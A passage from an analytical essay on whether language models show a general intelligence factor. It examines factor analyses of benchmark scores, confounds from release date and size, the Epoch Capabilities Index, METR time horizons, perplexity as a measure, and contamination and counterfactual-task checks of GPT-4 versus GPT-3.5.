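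The weights on the five benchmarks ranged from 0.44 to 0.46, and exactly equal weights would be 0.447. Krakauer's factor scores, 14 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 58 for GPT-4, are therefore almost the same as an equally weighted average of standardised scores would give. Factor analysis supplied the weights, but someone still had to choose the five benchmarks.

### Release dates, sizes and copies

Newer models are usually better at most things, which can create a general factor even if abilities are otherwise unrelated. Suppose that coding and law scores have no correlation among models released in the same year, and that each has a standard deviation of 10 points around the year's average. Both averages rise by 15 points a year for five years, with equally many models in each year. When we pool the models, differences between years contribute 450 to each test's variance, and differences within years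 contribute 100. The correlation between coding and law is then 450/550, or 0.82.

That is also the average correlation in Krakauer's data, so it was important to check the effect of time. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each core benchmark's scores by release date and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive. Time therefore explains part of the factor but probably not all of it, although a straight line can miss sudden bursts of progress.

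Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, reached a less certain result. The study covered 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations, each a model set to reason a particular amount. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. In a separate factor analysis, release date explained about half the variation in scores on the main factor. Adjusting for date reduced that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty interval ran from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Zhu had predicted a fall of at least 15 points before the analysis, and reported the 14.9-point fall as a miss.

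Size has a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) studied a leaderboard of openly available models and concluded that the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size. According to Zhu's summary, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size. Nothing comparable affects intelligence tests for people, because people don't vary in size nearly as much as models do.

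But adjusting for date or size also removes real differences in ability. A larger model may be better at law and coding because it is larger, and a newer one because its developers found a better way to train it. A score adjusted for date shows whether GPT-4 was good for its time, but the 2023 claim was about how it compared with earlier models.

Comparisons of benchmark correlations can also mislead when the benchmarks cover models from different periods. The research organisation Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 within a category such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between categories. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years of models tend to correlate more strongly, because an old model and a new one will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. One of its benchmarks includes models from 2019 to 2025,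 and another includes only those released since December 2024.

Near-copies of models can also push the correlations between tests toward 1 or −1. With only two models, any two tests correlate at exactly 1 or −1, unless the models tie on one of them. If a sample contained 500 slightly altered copies of each, most correlations would still be close to 1 or −1, although the sample would have only two distinct models. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed those with nearly identical scores, those no longer on the website they used, and those with similar names and the same size. The results hardly changed as the sample shrank from 2,415 to 1,599 to 591. This is reassuring, but models with different names may still be derived from the same model.

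*CogBattery* (2026) accounts for similarities between related models by sorting 54 models into 23 families and resampling whole families to estimate uncertainty. It also tests predictions on families left out of the calculation. Copies do not always strengthen the factor, since the main factor's share rose to 90.2% when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model.

### Whether the factor has weakened

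Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked around early 2024 and then declined. On this account, developers had been following much the same recipe of larger models and more data, so models improved at everything together. They then began to specialise, for instance by training some models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer divided the models into four periods and analysed each one separately, using the core benchmarks without GPQA Diamond:

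| Period | Models | First component's share | Second eigenvalue, as printed | Second eigenvalue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

The paper counts a second factor when its eigenvalue is above 1, and reports that this happens in the first and last periods. But the printed eigenvalues are too large, because the eigenvalues of four standardised tests must add up to 4. In the last period, the first eigenvalue is 64% of 4, or 2.56, and the printed second one is 1.88, so those two alone add up to 4.44.

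The formula in the paper suggests why. With n models, common software divides by n when it calculates the variance to standardise scores, but Krakauer's formula for the correlations divides by n − 1. This mismatch multiplies every eigenvalue by n/(n − 1), which makes little difference with 100 models but adds a third with four. Correcting it reduces 1.24 to 0.83 and 1.88 to 1.41, so only the last period passes the cut-off. The paper's appendix gives 0.24 and 0.42 for the two middle periods, which match the corrected values. The first component's shares are unaffected because the error cancels out.

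Four models are too few to establish a drop from 92% to 64%. Krakauer's appendix shows that with seven models, unrelated scores would produce a first component explaining 64% or more of the variance about one time in 20. With four models, by a rough calculation, the first component from such scores would explain about 60% on average. Krakauer acknowledges that the second factor in the last period is unconfirmed.

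The fall between the two middle periods, from 92% to 80% on four benchmarks and from 92% to 77% on all five, has better support. But each figure still comes from only seven or eight models, and specialisation may not be the cause. Once most models score above 90% on a test, many of the remaining differences are due to chance or faulty questions, so the test's correlations with other tests tend to fall. When Krakauer instead added models one at a time in order of release, the first component's share stayed above 90% on the four benchmarks.

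Krakauer also removed the first component from the five-benchmark scores and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as evidence that models gain one skill at the expense of another, but most of the negative correlation results from the way the component is removed. If the component weights the benchmarks equally, removing it means subtracting each model's average from its five standardised scores, so the remainders must add up to zero. If the remainders also have equal variance, their average correlation must be −0.25, whatever the models are like. The individual correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, which suggests that they have something in common beyond the general factor.

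The paper puts similar emphasis on a small change in the component's weights. When the model DeepSeek V3 entered the sample, the component's direction turned by 6.4 degrees. The cosine of that angle is 0.994, where 1 would mean no change, so the old and new weights are nearly the same. Krakauer nevertheless describes the turn as a change in what general intelligence might mean.

### Why a factor need not be a cause

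Even a strong, stable factor doesn't show that one ability causes the scores. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that many unrelated causes can produce the same correlations. Suppose performance depends on many independent elements, such as individual facts and small procedures, and each test draws on a random selection of them. If one test uses a fraction p of the elements and another uses a fraction q, then on average both tests use a fraction pq of the elements.

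If there are N elements and each contributes a variance of 1, the tests have variances of pN and qN, and their covariance is pqN. Their correlation is therefore

pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq)

If every test draws on 80% of the elements, every pair of tests correlates at 0.8. Five such tests have a first eigenvalue of 4.2, as in the earlier example, even though no single ability affects them all.

A defender of general intelligence could reply, with some justification, that having many useful elements is a general ability. In Thomson's model, the first component roughly tracks how well a test-taker does on the elements as a whole, and a higher total usually means a better result on a new test drawn from the same pool. Whether the total has a single cause may not matter for ranking models, but it matters more to a developer. Improving a single underlying ability would raise every score, while training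 on a few elements helps only with the tests that use them.

Other theories explain the correlations through development. On the mutualist view, abilities help one another grow, as when a larger vocabulary makes reading easier and reading then adds to vocabulary. Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical summary, the first component of a set of tests, from g as a mental capacity that would explain that component. Finding the component does not show that the capacity exists.

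Language models' scores on different tests could rise together without any general skill at solving unfamiliar problems. Developers train models on much of the same internet text, and a model that learns more from that text will pick up more history, chemistry and programming together. Developers also try to raise scores on many popular benchmarks at once.

### What remains after the first dimension

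Researchers disagree about how many factors explain the scores. Ilić and Gignac kept one, based on parallel analysis. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks and three factors, which it interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text). Zhu cites another study that found eight factors using looser rules. *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to studies that apply factor analysis without meeting its preconditions. One precondition is that the tests cover most of the relevant aspects of intelligence, and psychologists spent decades working towards that coverage in tests for people.

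Prediction can also test whether one dimension is enough. Zhu removed one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. For four benchmarks of professional and multi-step work, a single average explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. Parallel analysis had kept only one factor, so a dimension can be too weak to pass that test and still improve predictions. But the improvement was small, and it disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

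Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks more closely at the second dimension. It covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and it fills in missing scores with estimates from similar models. The first component had positive weights on the main benchmarks and accounted for about half the variance. This is well below Krakauer's 90%, but Krakauer used only five benchmarks, all text-based.

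The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer, does office work or plays a factory-building game, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The post's author showed the weights to a colleague, who said "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. A high score means that a model is relatively stronger on the positively weighted tests than on the negatively weighted ones, not that it is better overall.

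In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) separately analyzed 84 models and 133 benchmarks and also found that two dimensions predicted missing scores best. They kept one setting per model and one version of each benchmark so that near-copies would not create the pattern. Their second dimension also had older Claude models at one end, but the benchmarks differed. Coding and long documents were at Claude's end, while competition mathematics and web search were at the other. Difficult mathematics is opposite Claude in both analyses, but the second dimension is otherwise less settled than the first.

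Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the first dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want models that do everything and developers work on each ability in turn. The two worlds would produce similar tables of scores. Epoch AI considers Claude's profile slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding and computer tasks did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

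An unusual benchmark that nobody had trained models for could provide better evidence. If scores on it still correlated strongly with the first dimension, that would favour the deep explanation. But as the post points out, outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Some transfer between tasks is also compatible with Thomson's model, because a new test may happen to use elements that a language model already has.

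### What a factor score implies about GPT-4

A general factor describes differences within a population of models, so finding a strong factor among 591 models doesn't show that any one of them is general. A weaker factor also doesn't mean that models have become narrower. Suppose that every model released this year beats every model from 2023 on all tests, but this year's models differ more in what they do best. The factor could then be weaker among this year's models than among the 2023 models.

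A model's factor score also depends on which other models are included. Krakauer set the lowest-scoring model, Llama 2 70B Chat, at 0 and the highest at 100. If someone added a model that would score 150 on this scale, then rescaled the scores with the same factor weights, GPT-4's score would fall from 58 to about 39 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 14 to about 9. The order would not change, so this does not affect claims that need only a ranking.

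The more serious problem is that a factor score can rank a narrower model first. When the weights are nearly equal, the score is nearly an average, so great strength in a few areas can raise it as much as moderate strength in many. In the earlier example of two models and five task families, the narrower model had the higher average. It also gets the higher factor score if scores in each family vary equally across the sample.

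The strong first dimension makes GPT-4's lead on five benchmarks more informative than it would otherwise be. When tests correlate strongly, a model that is well ahead on several will probably be ahead on similar ones that nobody has tried. Zeng and Papailiopoulos could predict a model's other published results from five well-chosen scores, with a typical error of about four points. So GPT-4 probably did have a broad lead over GPT-3.5 on the kinds of benchmark that people already use. The wider claim of more general intelligence would also require GPT-4 to lead in task families unlike the ones that produced the factor.

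## Putting models on a single scale

Krakauer's factor analysis left out 20 of 39 models because each lacked a score on at least one core benchmark. Gaps like this are normal. Developers drop tests that have become easy, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no useful test in common. Several groups have therefore tried to build a scale that can include any model, whichever tests it was run on.

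People want to put models on a single scale to support two kinds of claim. The first kind, such as "GPT-4 has more general intelligence than GPT-3.5", requires only that the scale rank the models correctly. The second kind, such as "GPT-4 was a bigger step than GPT-5" or "progress has sped up", compares the sizes of gaps. It requires an interval scale, on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in general intelligence. A scale can rank models correctly and still be misleading about the sizes of the gaps between them.

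### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links models

An item response model is a statistical model that predicts success from a test-taker's ability and a test's difficulty. Psychologists use such models to compare people who took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the idea to AI:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is a model's capability and D is a benchmark's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The slope, α, sets how sharply scores rise around that point.

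Suppose an old model scores 73% on an easy benchmark and a newer model scores 95%. With a slope of 1, a score of 73% puts the old model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty, and 95% puts the newer model about three units above it, a gap of about two units. On a harder benchmark with the same slope, the newer model scores 12% and a third, still newer model scores 50%, which is another gap of about two units. The third model is therefore about four units ahead of the first, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

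The slopes are also unknown, and one shared model is not enough to find them. If the harder benchmark had a slope of 2, its scores of 12% and 50% would be one unit apart instead of two. Researchers need at least two models with informative scores on both benchmarks, so they can compare the gap between the models on each. Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations of 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

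Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now combines 41 benchmarks. The scores don't determine the zero point or the size of a unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as thermometer makers chose two fixed points. Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026 include these scores:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 113.0 | 105.1 to 117.6 |
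| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 118.2 | 108.8 to 121.2 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 121.9 | 116.0 to 124.2 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | fixed |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in those data, which don't include GPT-6.2 Astra. The March version of GPT-4 is 13 points ahead of the June version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and their intervals don't overlap. But the June version of GPT-4 is less than four points ahead of the November version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and their intervals overlap considerably. The order may still be right, because errors in the two scores come partly from the same benchmarks and may largely cancel. The data also don't include the early version of GPT-4 that the Microsoft team tested.

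Some of the index's problems come from its benchmarks. It uses each benchmark's average score, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count roughly twice. Ho and colleagues also accept that no single number fully describes a model. For example, several Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. They kept to one dimension because it was simple and predicted scores on most benchmarks fairly well.

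### The curve sets the size of the steps

Suppose three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on one benchmark. To say how far apart they are in capability, we have to choose a curve. The logistic curve is the usual choice, but statisticians also use the complementary log-log curve, 1 − exp(−exp(x)), which approaches 100% faster than it leaves 0%. Its mirror image, exp(−exp(−x)), does the opposite. With a slope of 1, the three curves give these steps:

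| Curve | From 27% to 50% | From 50% to 88% | Second step ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.0 |
| Complementary log-log | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
| Its mirror image | 0.64 | 1.69 | 2.7 |

All three put the models in the same order, but they disagree about how much bigger the second step is.

More data can rule out some curves, because a single shape has to fit every benchmark. But even a perfect fit doesn't settle the size of the steps. The logistic formula with a slope of 1 can also be written as

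σ(C − D) = S / (S + T), where S = e^C and T = e^D

Three models with C values of 0, 1 and 2 are evenly spaced on the C scale. Their S values are 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so on the S scale the second gap is 2.7 times the first. Both versions predict the same scores, so no benchmark result could support one over the other. Someone has to decide whether equal steps in capability are equal differences in C or in S.

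A 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues more broadly that there is no good y-axis for charting AI capability. It points out that a score has to be linked to what the test measures, and that in turn to what people care about. When these links are loose, scores can still show who is better without showing by how much. If you get 6 out of 10 in a maths test and a friend gets 4, you are probably better at maths, but that doesn't mean you are 50% better.

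Researchers could choose benchmarks that all have the same slope. One unit of capability would then multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark, which would give the unit a clear meaning. But it would be a unit of success at benchmark questions, and how that relates to intelligence would still be unknown. Alternatively, researchers could drop the assumption that all benchmarks have the same curve shape, but then they could only rank the models.

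The essay goes slightly too far in treating the unit as meaningless when slopes are unequal. A ten-point gain still multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor wherever a model starts, although the factor differs between benchmarks. The real weakness is inferring intelligence from success on benchmarks.

Epoch AI calls its scale linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, though it says other things people care about need not rise in proportion. The curve rests on the plausible assumption that a model's score rises roughly in line with its capability unless the benchmark is far too easy or too hard. Ho and colleagues gave their statistical model no information about release dates or computing power, yet the estimated capabilities of the best language models rose in nearly a straight line over time. Within families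 of models trained in the same way, they assumed that capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

Straight lines make a scale convenient for forecasting, but they don't show that its units are equal amounts of intelligence. Plotting capability as S would have shown an exponential rise instead, with the same information in the chart. The essay's author concedes that changing the curve would mostly affect details, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' ranks. But the index puts the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 at 13.2 points and the step from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 at 12.5, and another curve could easily make the second step the larger one.

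### Four scales instead of one

The index works less well if people are added, because a single scale requires the same benchmark to be harder for everyone. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and score close to chance on GPQA's science questions, whereas many models do well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI.

A version of the index published in September 2026 scores each test-taker on four abilities. Each benchmark weights the abilities differently, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Its makers named them after the benchmarks that best defined them: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long practical tasks) and legacy question answering (older tests that most recent models haven't taken). The test-takers also include nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts.

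The four-axis version predicted scores left out of the calculation much better than a single axis did. But only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks was filled in, and the average test-taker had about six scores. With so little data, repeated runs settled on different axes. They still produced different axes when experts were required to be at least as good as generalists on every axis, and committees at least as good as their members. The runs converged on one set of axes only after the calculation also included an expectation that each new release in a family of models would improve on the last.

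That expectation is reasonable for filling gaps, and strong enough data can override it. But because the calculation is tilted towards newer models from the start, the scores are weaker evidence that a new model has more of anything than its predecessor, as with GPT-4 and the models before it.

In six of the ten final runs, the best models had probably passed the average adult on fluid intelligence. The other four runs placed the groups of people differently, and in those the best models had not passed the average adult. Both versions fitted the scores equally well. On scientific knowledge, the best models were above every human group, though the makers think this reflects recall more than an ability to do science. Using four axes also brings back the problem of how to weight them, because two models can each lead on two axes.

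### Time horizons

Hours and minutes are easier to understand than index points. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with the METR researcher David Rein, puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model may finish such a task much faster.

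METR estimates the horizon, h, from

probability of success = σ(α(log h − log t))

where t is the time people need. This is the same curve as Epoch AI's, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. The advantage is that a stopwatch determines the difficulty, so researchers don't have to estimate it from other models' scores. Choosing between hours and the logarithm of hours is the same choice as between S and C.

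Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 290 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, reached 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, that one update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined, because it added 429 minutes to 290. The essay treats this conclusion as absurd. According to the essay, the time people need rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so minutes exaggerate progress at the top of the scale. Measured in doublings, the update is about 1.3, while going from one minute to 290 takes more than eight.

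The times also depend on who is timed. METR's own staff were about ten times faster than other people at tasks taken from METR's code. If everyone METR timed had been twice as fast, each model's horizon would be half as long, although the order of the models and the ratios between their horizons would stay the same. Hours are still worth reporting because employers pay for work by the hour, which arguably makes hours a fair measure of a model's usefulness. But usefulness for software work is a narrower property than general intelligence.

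The method can even rank models in the wrong order. Opus 4.6 failed some of the shortest tasks, and changing those failures to successes lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%. This happens because the failures make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. A model that passed those tasks and otherwise had the same results would dominate Opus 4.6 but get a shorter horizon. Epoch AI's formula is safer in this respect because it fits a slope to each benchmark, not to each model. If the slopes and difficulties stay fixed, a higher score can't lower a model's estimated capability.

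Time horizons are related to performance elsewhere. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon for some of the models, and it explained 85% of the variation. We would expect this if a strong general factor runs through all the tests, but the fit doesn't make a set of software tasks a sample of all mental tasks. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa corrected misreadings of time horizons in January 2026, and Alexander Barry examined in March how the estimates change with the statistical model.

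### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI found that the best ECI scores rose by 6 points a year before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and by 14 points a year afterwards. Ho and colleagues had already found that the pace of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, but when they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time. Epoch AI also found a smaller, 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

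A sudden doubling in speed would still be a doubling under another smooth curve, because changing the curve would multiply the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor. A gradual change could disappear under another curve, since steady progress in C looks like accelerating progress in S. The ECI trend lines are based on only 23 record-setting models, so it is hard to tell whether the change was sudden.

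The essay offers another explanation, which is that the scale may measure something different at the top than it does lower down. Many benchmarks from 2024 onwards tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models were built to do. These benchmarks also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. As they came to dominate the top of the index, "capability" may have shifted towards what the new models did best, which would make their progress look faster.

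METR's tasks are also of two kinds. Roughly the easiest quarter are short, single-step software actions, and most of the rest are longer jobs. Small improvements matter more in a long job. If a model must get all ten steps of a job right, raising its success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises its chance of finishing from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement would therefore produce a bend where the tasks change from short actions to long jobs, and the chart of METR scores bends at about that point. If this is right, the two measures share a flaw, and their agreement is weak evidence of a real acceleration.

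The essay calls the case far from conclusive. WeirdML, a single coding benchmark without such a seam, showed no acceleration, as the essay's explanation predicts. But Epoch AI has another explanation, which is that WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers had not focused their recent training on such conditions. Three of the four measures in Epoch AI's study did show acceleration.

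Comparing different companies' models provides a better test. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 break appeared in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, which began improving faster only in late 2025. If steeper benchmarks alone had caused the break, both companies' models should have begun improving faster when they reached the same part of the scale. A tilt towards reasoning could still explain the difference, since OpenAI released reasoning models first. But in that case the models did improve at reasoning, and the dispute is about how much weight the scale should give reasoning.

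### Prediction loss

The units of prediction loss don't depend on a choice of benchmarks or on timing people. A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and one of 0.9 gives 0.11, so a lower loss means better prediction. Researchers measure loss on text the model has not seen. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

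*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers use this measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most other techniques draw on intelligence that a model has already gained by learning to predict text. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a better predictor can store the same text in a smaller file. Equal drops in loss save equal space per token, so loss is an interval scale for compression.

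OpenAI measured its models on code held back from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the three models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. The improvement in loss from GPT-4 to the mathematics model (0.15) is less than twice the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (0.08), and few people would guess from these numbers what the later model could do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

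*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) plotted models' average benchmark scores against how well they compressed text and fitted a straight line. This supports using loss to predict scores, but it can't establish equal units of intelligence, because benchmark percentages don't have them either.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a finished model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving problems and writing code. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they are almost three years apart. Their ECI scores are 126 and 153. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and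 149. A measure of general intelligence that rated GPT-5.2 equal to GPT-4 would get one of the clear cases wrong.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used 19 reasoning models with public weights to estimate how much improvement loss doesn't capture. Among models with the same loss, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models were improving overall. Ivanov also describes a model that can never produce the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives some real text a probability of zero, but it could be as capable as you like in every other way.

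Less extreme differences can also distort a comparison. Models may divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token unless researchers correct for it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 divide text the same way, so this shouldn't affect their comparison. Training data can matter too. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares models on a set of benchmarks rather than by their loss on a fixed dataset, because the models had learned from different data. OpenAI's test text is all code, so a model might score better after training on more code. But Ivanov got similar results with code, web pages and a mixture of other text.

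The two scales diverge in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted OpenAI's losses and found that they fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The best ECI scores stayed on their trend of 14 points a year through June. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the delayed progress then arrived all at once. METR researchers have proposed that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Both scales could be accurate under either explanation. Anyone who says that intelligence grew seven times faster in 2026 has to explain why prediction should count for more than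 the tasks that models can do.

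## Checking what the scores measure

A model can score higher on any of these scales without becoming more intelligent. For example, its training data may have included the questions, or it may have had more time to answer them. Researchers can test most such explanations directly, and began doing so for GPT-4 within months of its release.

### Other reasons for a higher score

Five explanations come up repeatedly, and each has its own check:

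| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| Contamination: the training data contained test questions, answers or close copies | Compare scores on questions from before and after the training data ends, or change the questions so that remembered answers are wrong |
| Training aimed at the test: the developer used similar questions or the same answer format | Test the same skill in another format, or with unfamiliar requirements |
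| Better prompting | Try several prompts on every model |
| More computation at answer time | Compare models at equal budgets |
| Access to tools, such as web search | Give every model the same tools, and read the record of what it did with them |

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes contamination, where a model has trained on the test questions, from training aimed at a test without using its questions. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) illustrates why scores can be misleading even in the second case. A model that has seen three school maths questions may have to work out the fourth, but after seeing 10,000 it can answer the next by completing a familiar pattern.

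Such practice matters little if "more general intelligence" means average success, but a great deal if it means learning new tasks quickly.

Contamination can also be indirect. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) gives the example of a private genomics test whose questions never leaked but were written from published case reports in the training data. It recommends altering questions by renaming people, changing numbers or adding irrelevant clauses, and choosing the alterations before scoring any model. Otherwise a researcher could keep trying alterations until one lowered a particular model's score.

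Flawed questions and grading can also distort scores. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts found that these flaws made leading models look much worse than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol was reported to score 32% on one benchmark, but it scored over 87% on the questions the experts kept. Those questions may have been easier than the rest, so its true score on the whole benchmark is unknown.

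Lenient marking inflates scores. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter checks to half of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The success rates of the top five coding agents fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points, and the leader dropped to fifth. All of the top 30 agents changed rank, though ranks can change easily when many scores are close.

### GPT-4 before and after its training cutoff

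GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Horace He, a machine-learning engineer, noticed that it solved ten out of ten easy pre-2021 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of ten recent ones. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor followed this up in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* and found that GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. Easy problems are unlikely to have become much harder in a week, so memorisation is the better explanation. Given only a problem's title, GPT-4 also produced a link to its contest, although it had no internet access.

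OpenAI's published Codeforces result was not inflated in this way, because it was based on recent problems, on which GPT-4 did very poorly. Narayanan and Kapoor were more worried about the exams for people, most of which they could not divide by date. OpenAI had checked for contamination by searching the training data for three random 50-character passages from each question. That method misses a question that appears in the training data with different names and numbers.

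*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) extended the comparison to more problems from Codeforces and Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. GPT models' success varied significantly with a problem's release date and its popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Microsoft team had partly guarded against this by testing GPT-4 on 100 programming problems posted after 8 October 2022, and reported roughly human-level performance. So GPT-4 could solve some new problems, but its results on old ones were not a reliable way to estimate how many.

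The comparison with GPT-3.5 is less clear. Both models may have seen the same old problems, and whichever remembered more of them would have benefited more. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Melanie Mitchell changed details of an exam question in a way that would not have confused a person, but ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, got it wrong. A reader who tried the question on GPT-4 got the right answer every time. One question is weak evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor called for a larger experiment of the same kind.

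### Familiar tasks with different rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, ran such an experiment with 11 tasks, changing a rule in each but keeping the required reasoning as similar as possible. In one task, the models added two-digit numbers in base 9, where 5 + 6 = 12. In another, they predicted the output of programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0.

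A model might fail because it hasn't understood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues included simpler questions to check this. In base 9, for example, they asked for the number that follows a given one. GPT-4 got 90% of these right and GPT-3.5 got 77%.

These are some of the main results, as percentages, when the prompt told the models to think step by step:

| Task and change | GPT-4, usual | GPT-4, changed | GPT-3.5, usual | GPT-3.5, changed |
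|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition: base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 99.0 | 9.8 |
| Predicting program output: lists start at 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 54.0 | 10.6 |
| Logic: premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 65.4 | 42.0 |
| Drawing with code: upside down | 86.0 | 51.0 | 46.0 | 7.0 |
| Set, a card game: one rule reversed | 100.0 | 61.0 | 37.0 | 7.0 |
| Legality of chess openings: knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 60.2 | 48.9 |
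| Positions from compass directions: compass turned by 180° | 98.0 | 9.0 | 82.0 | 29.0 |

GPT-4 lost accuracy on every task. When it wasn't told to think step by step, its accuracy at addition fell from 100% in base 10 to 23.4% in base 9. It clearly relied to some extent on familiar versions of tasks. When asked to draw objects rotated or upside down, GPT-4 often drew them the usual way up or much more crudely. The unicorn was one of the objects it struggled with, which weakens Bubeck's favourite example.

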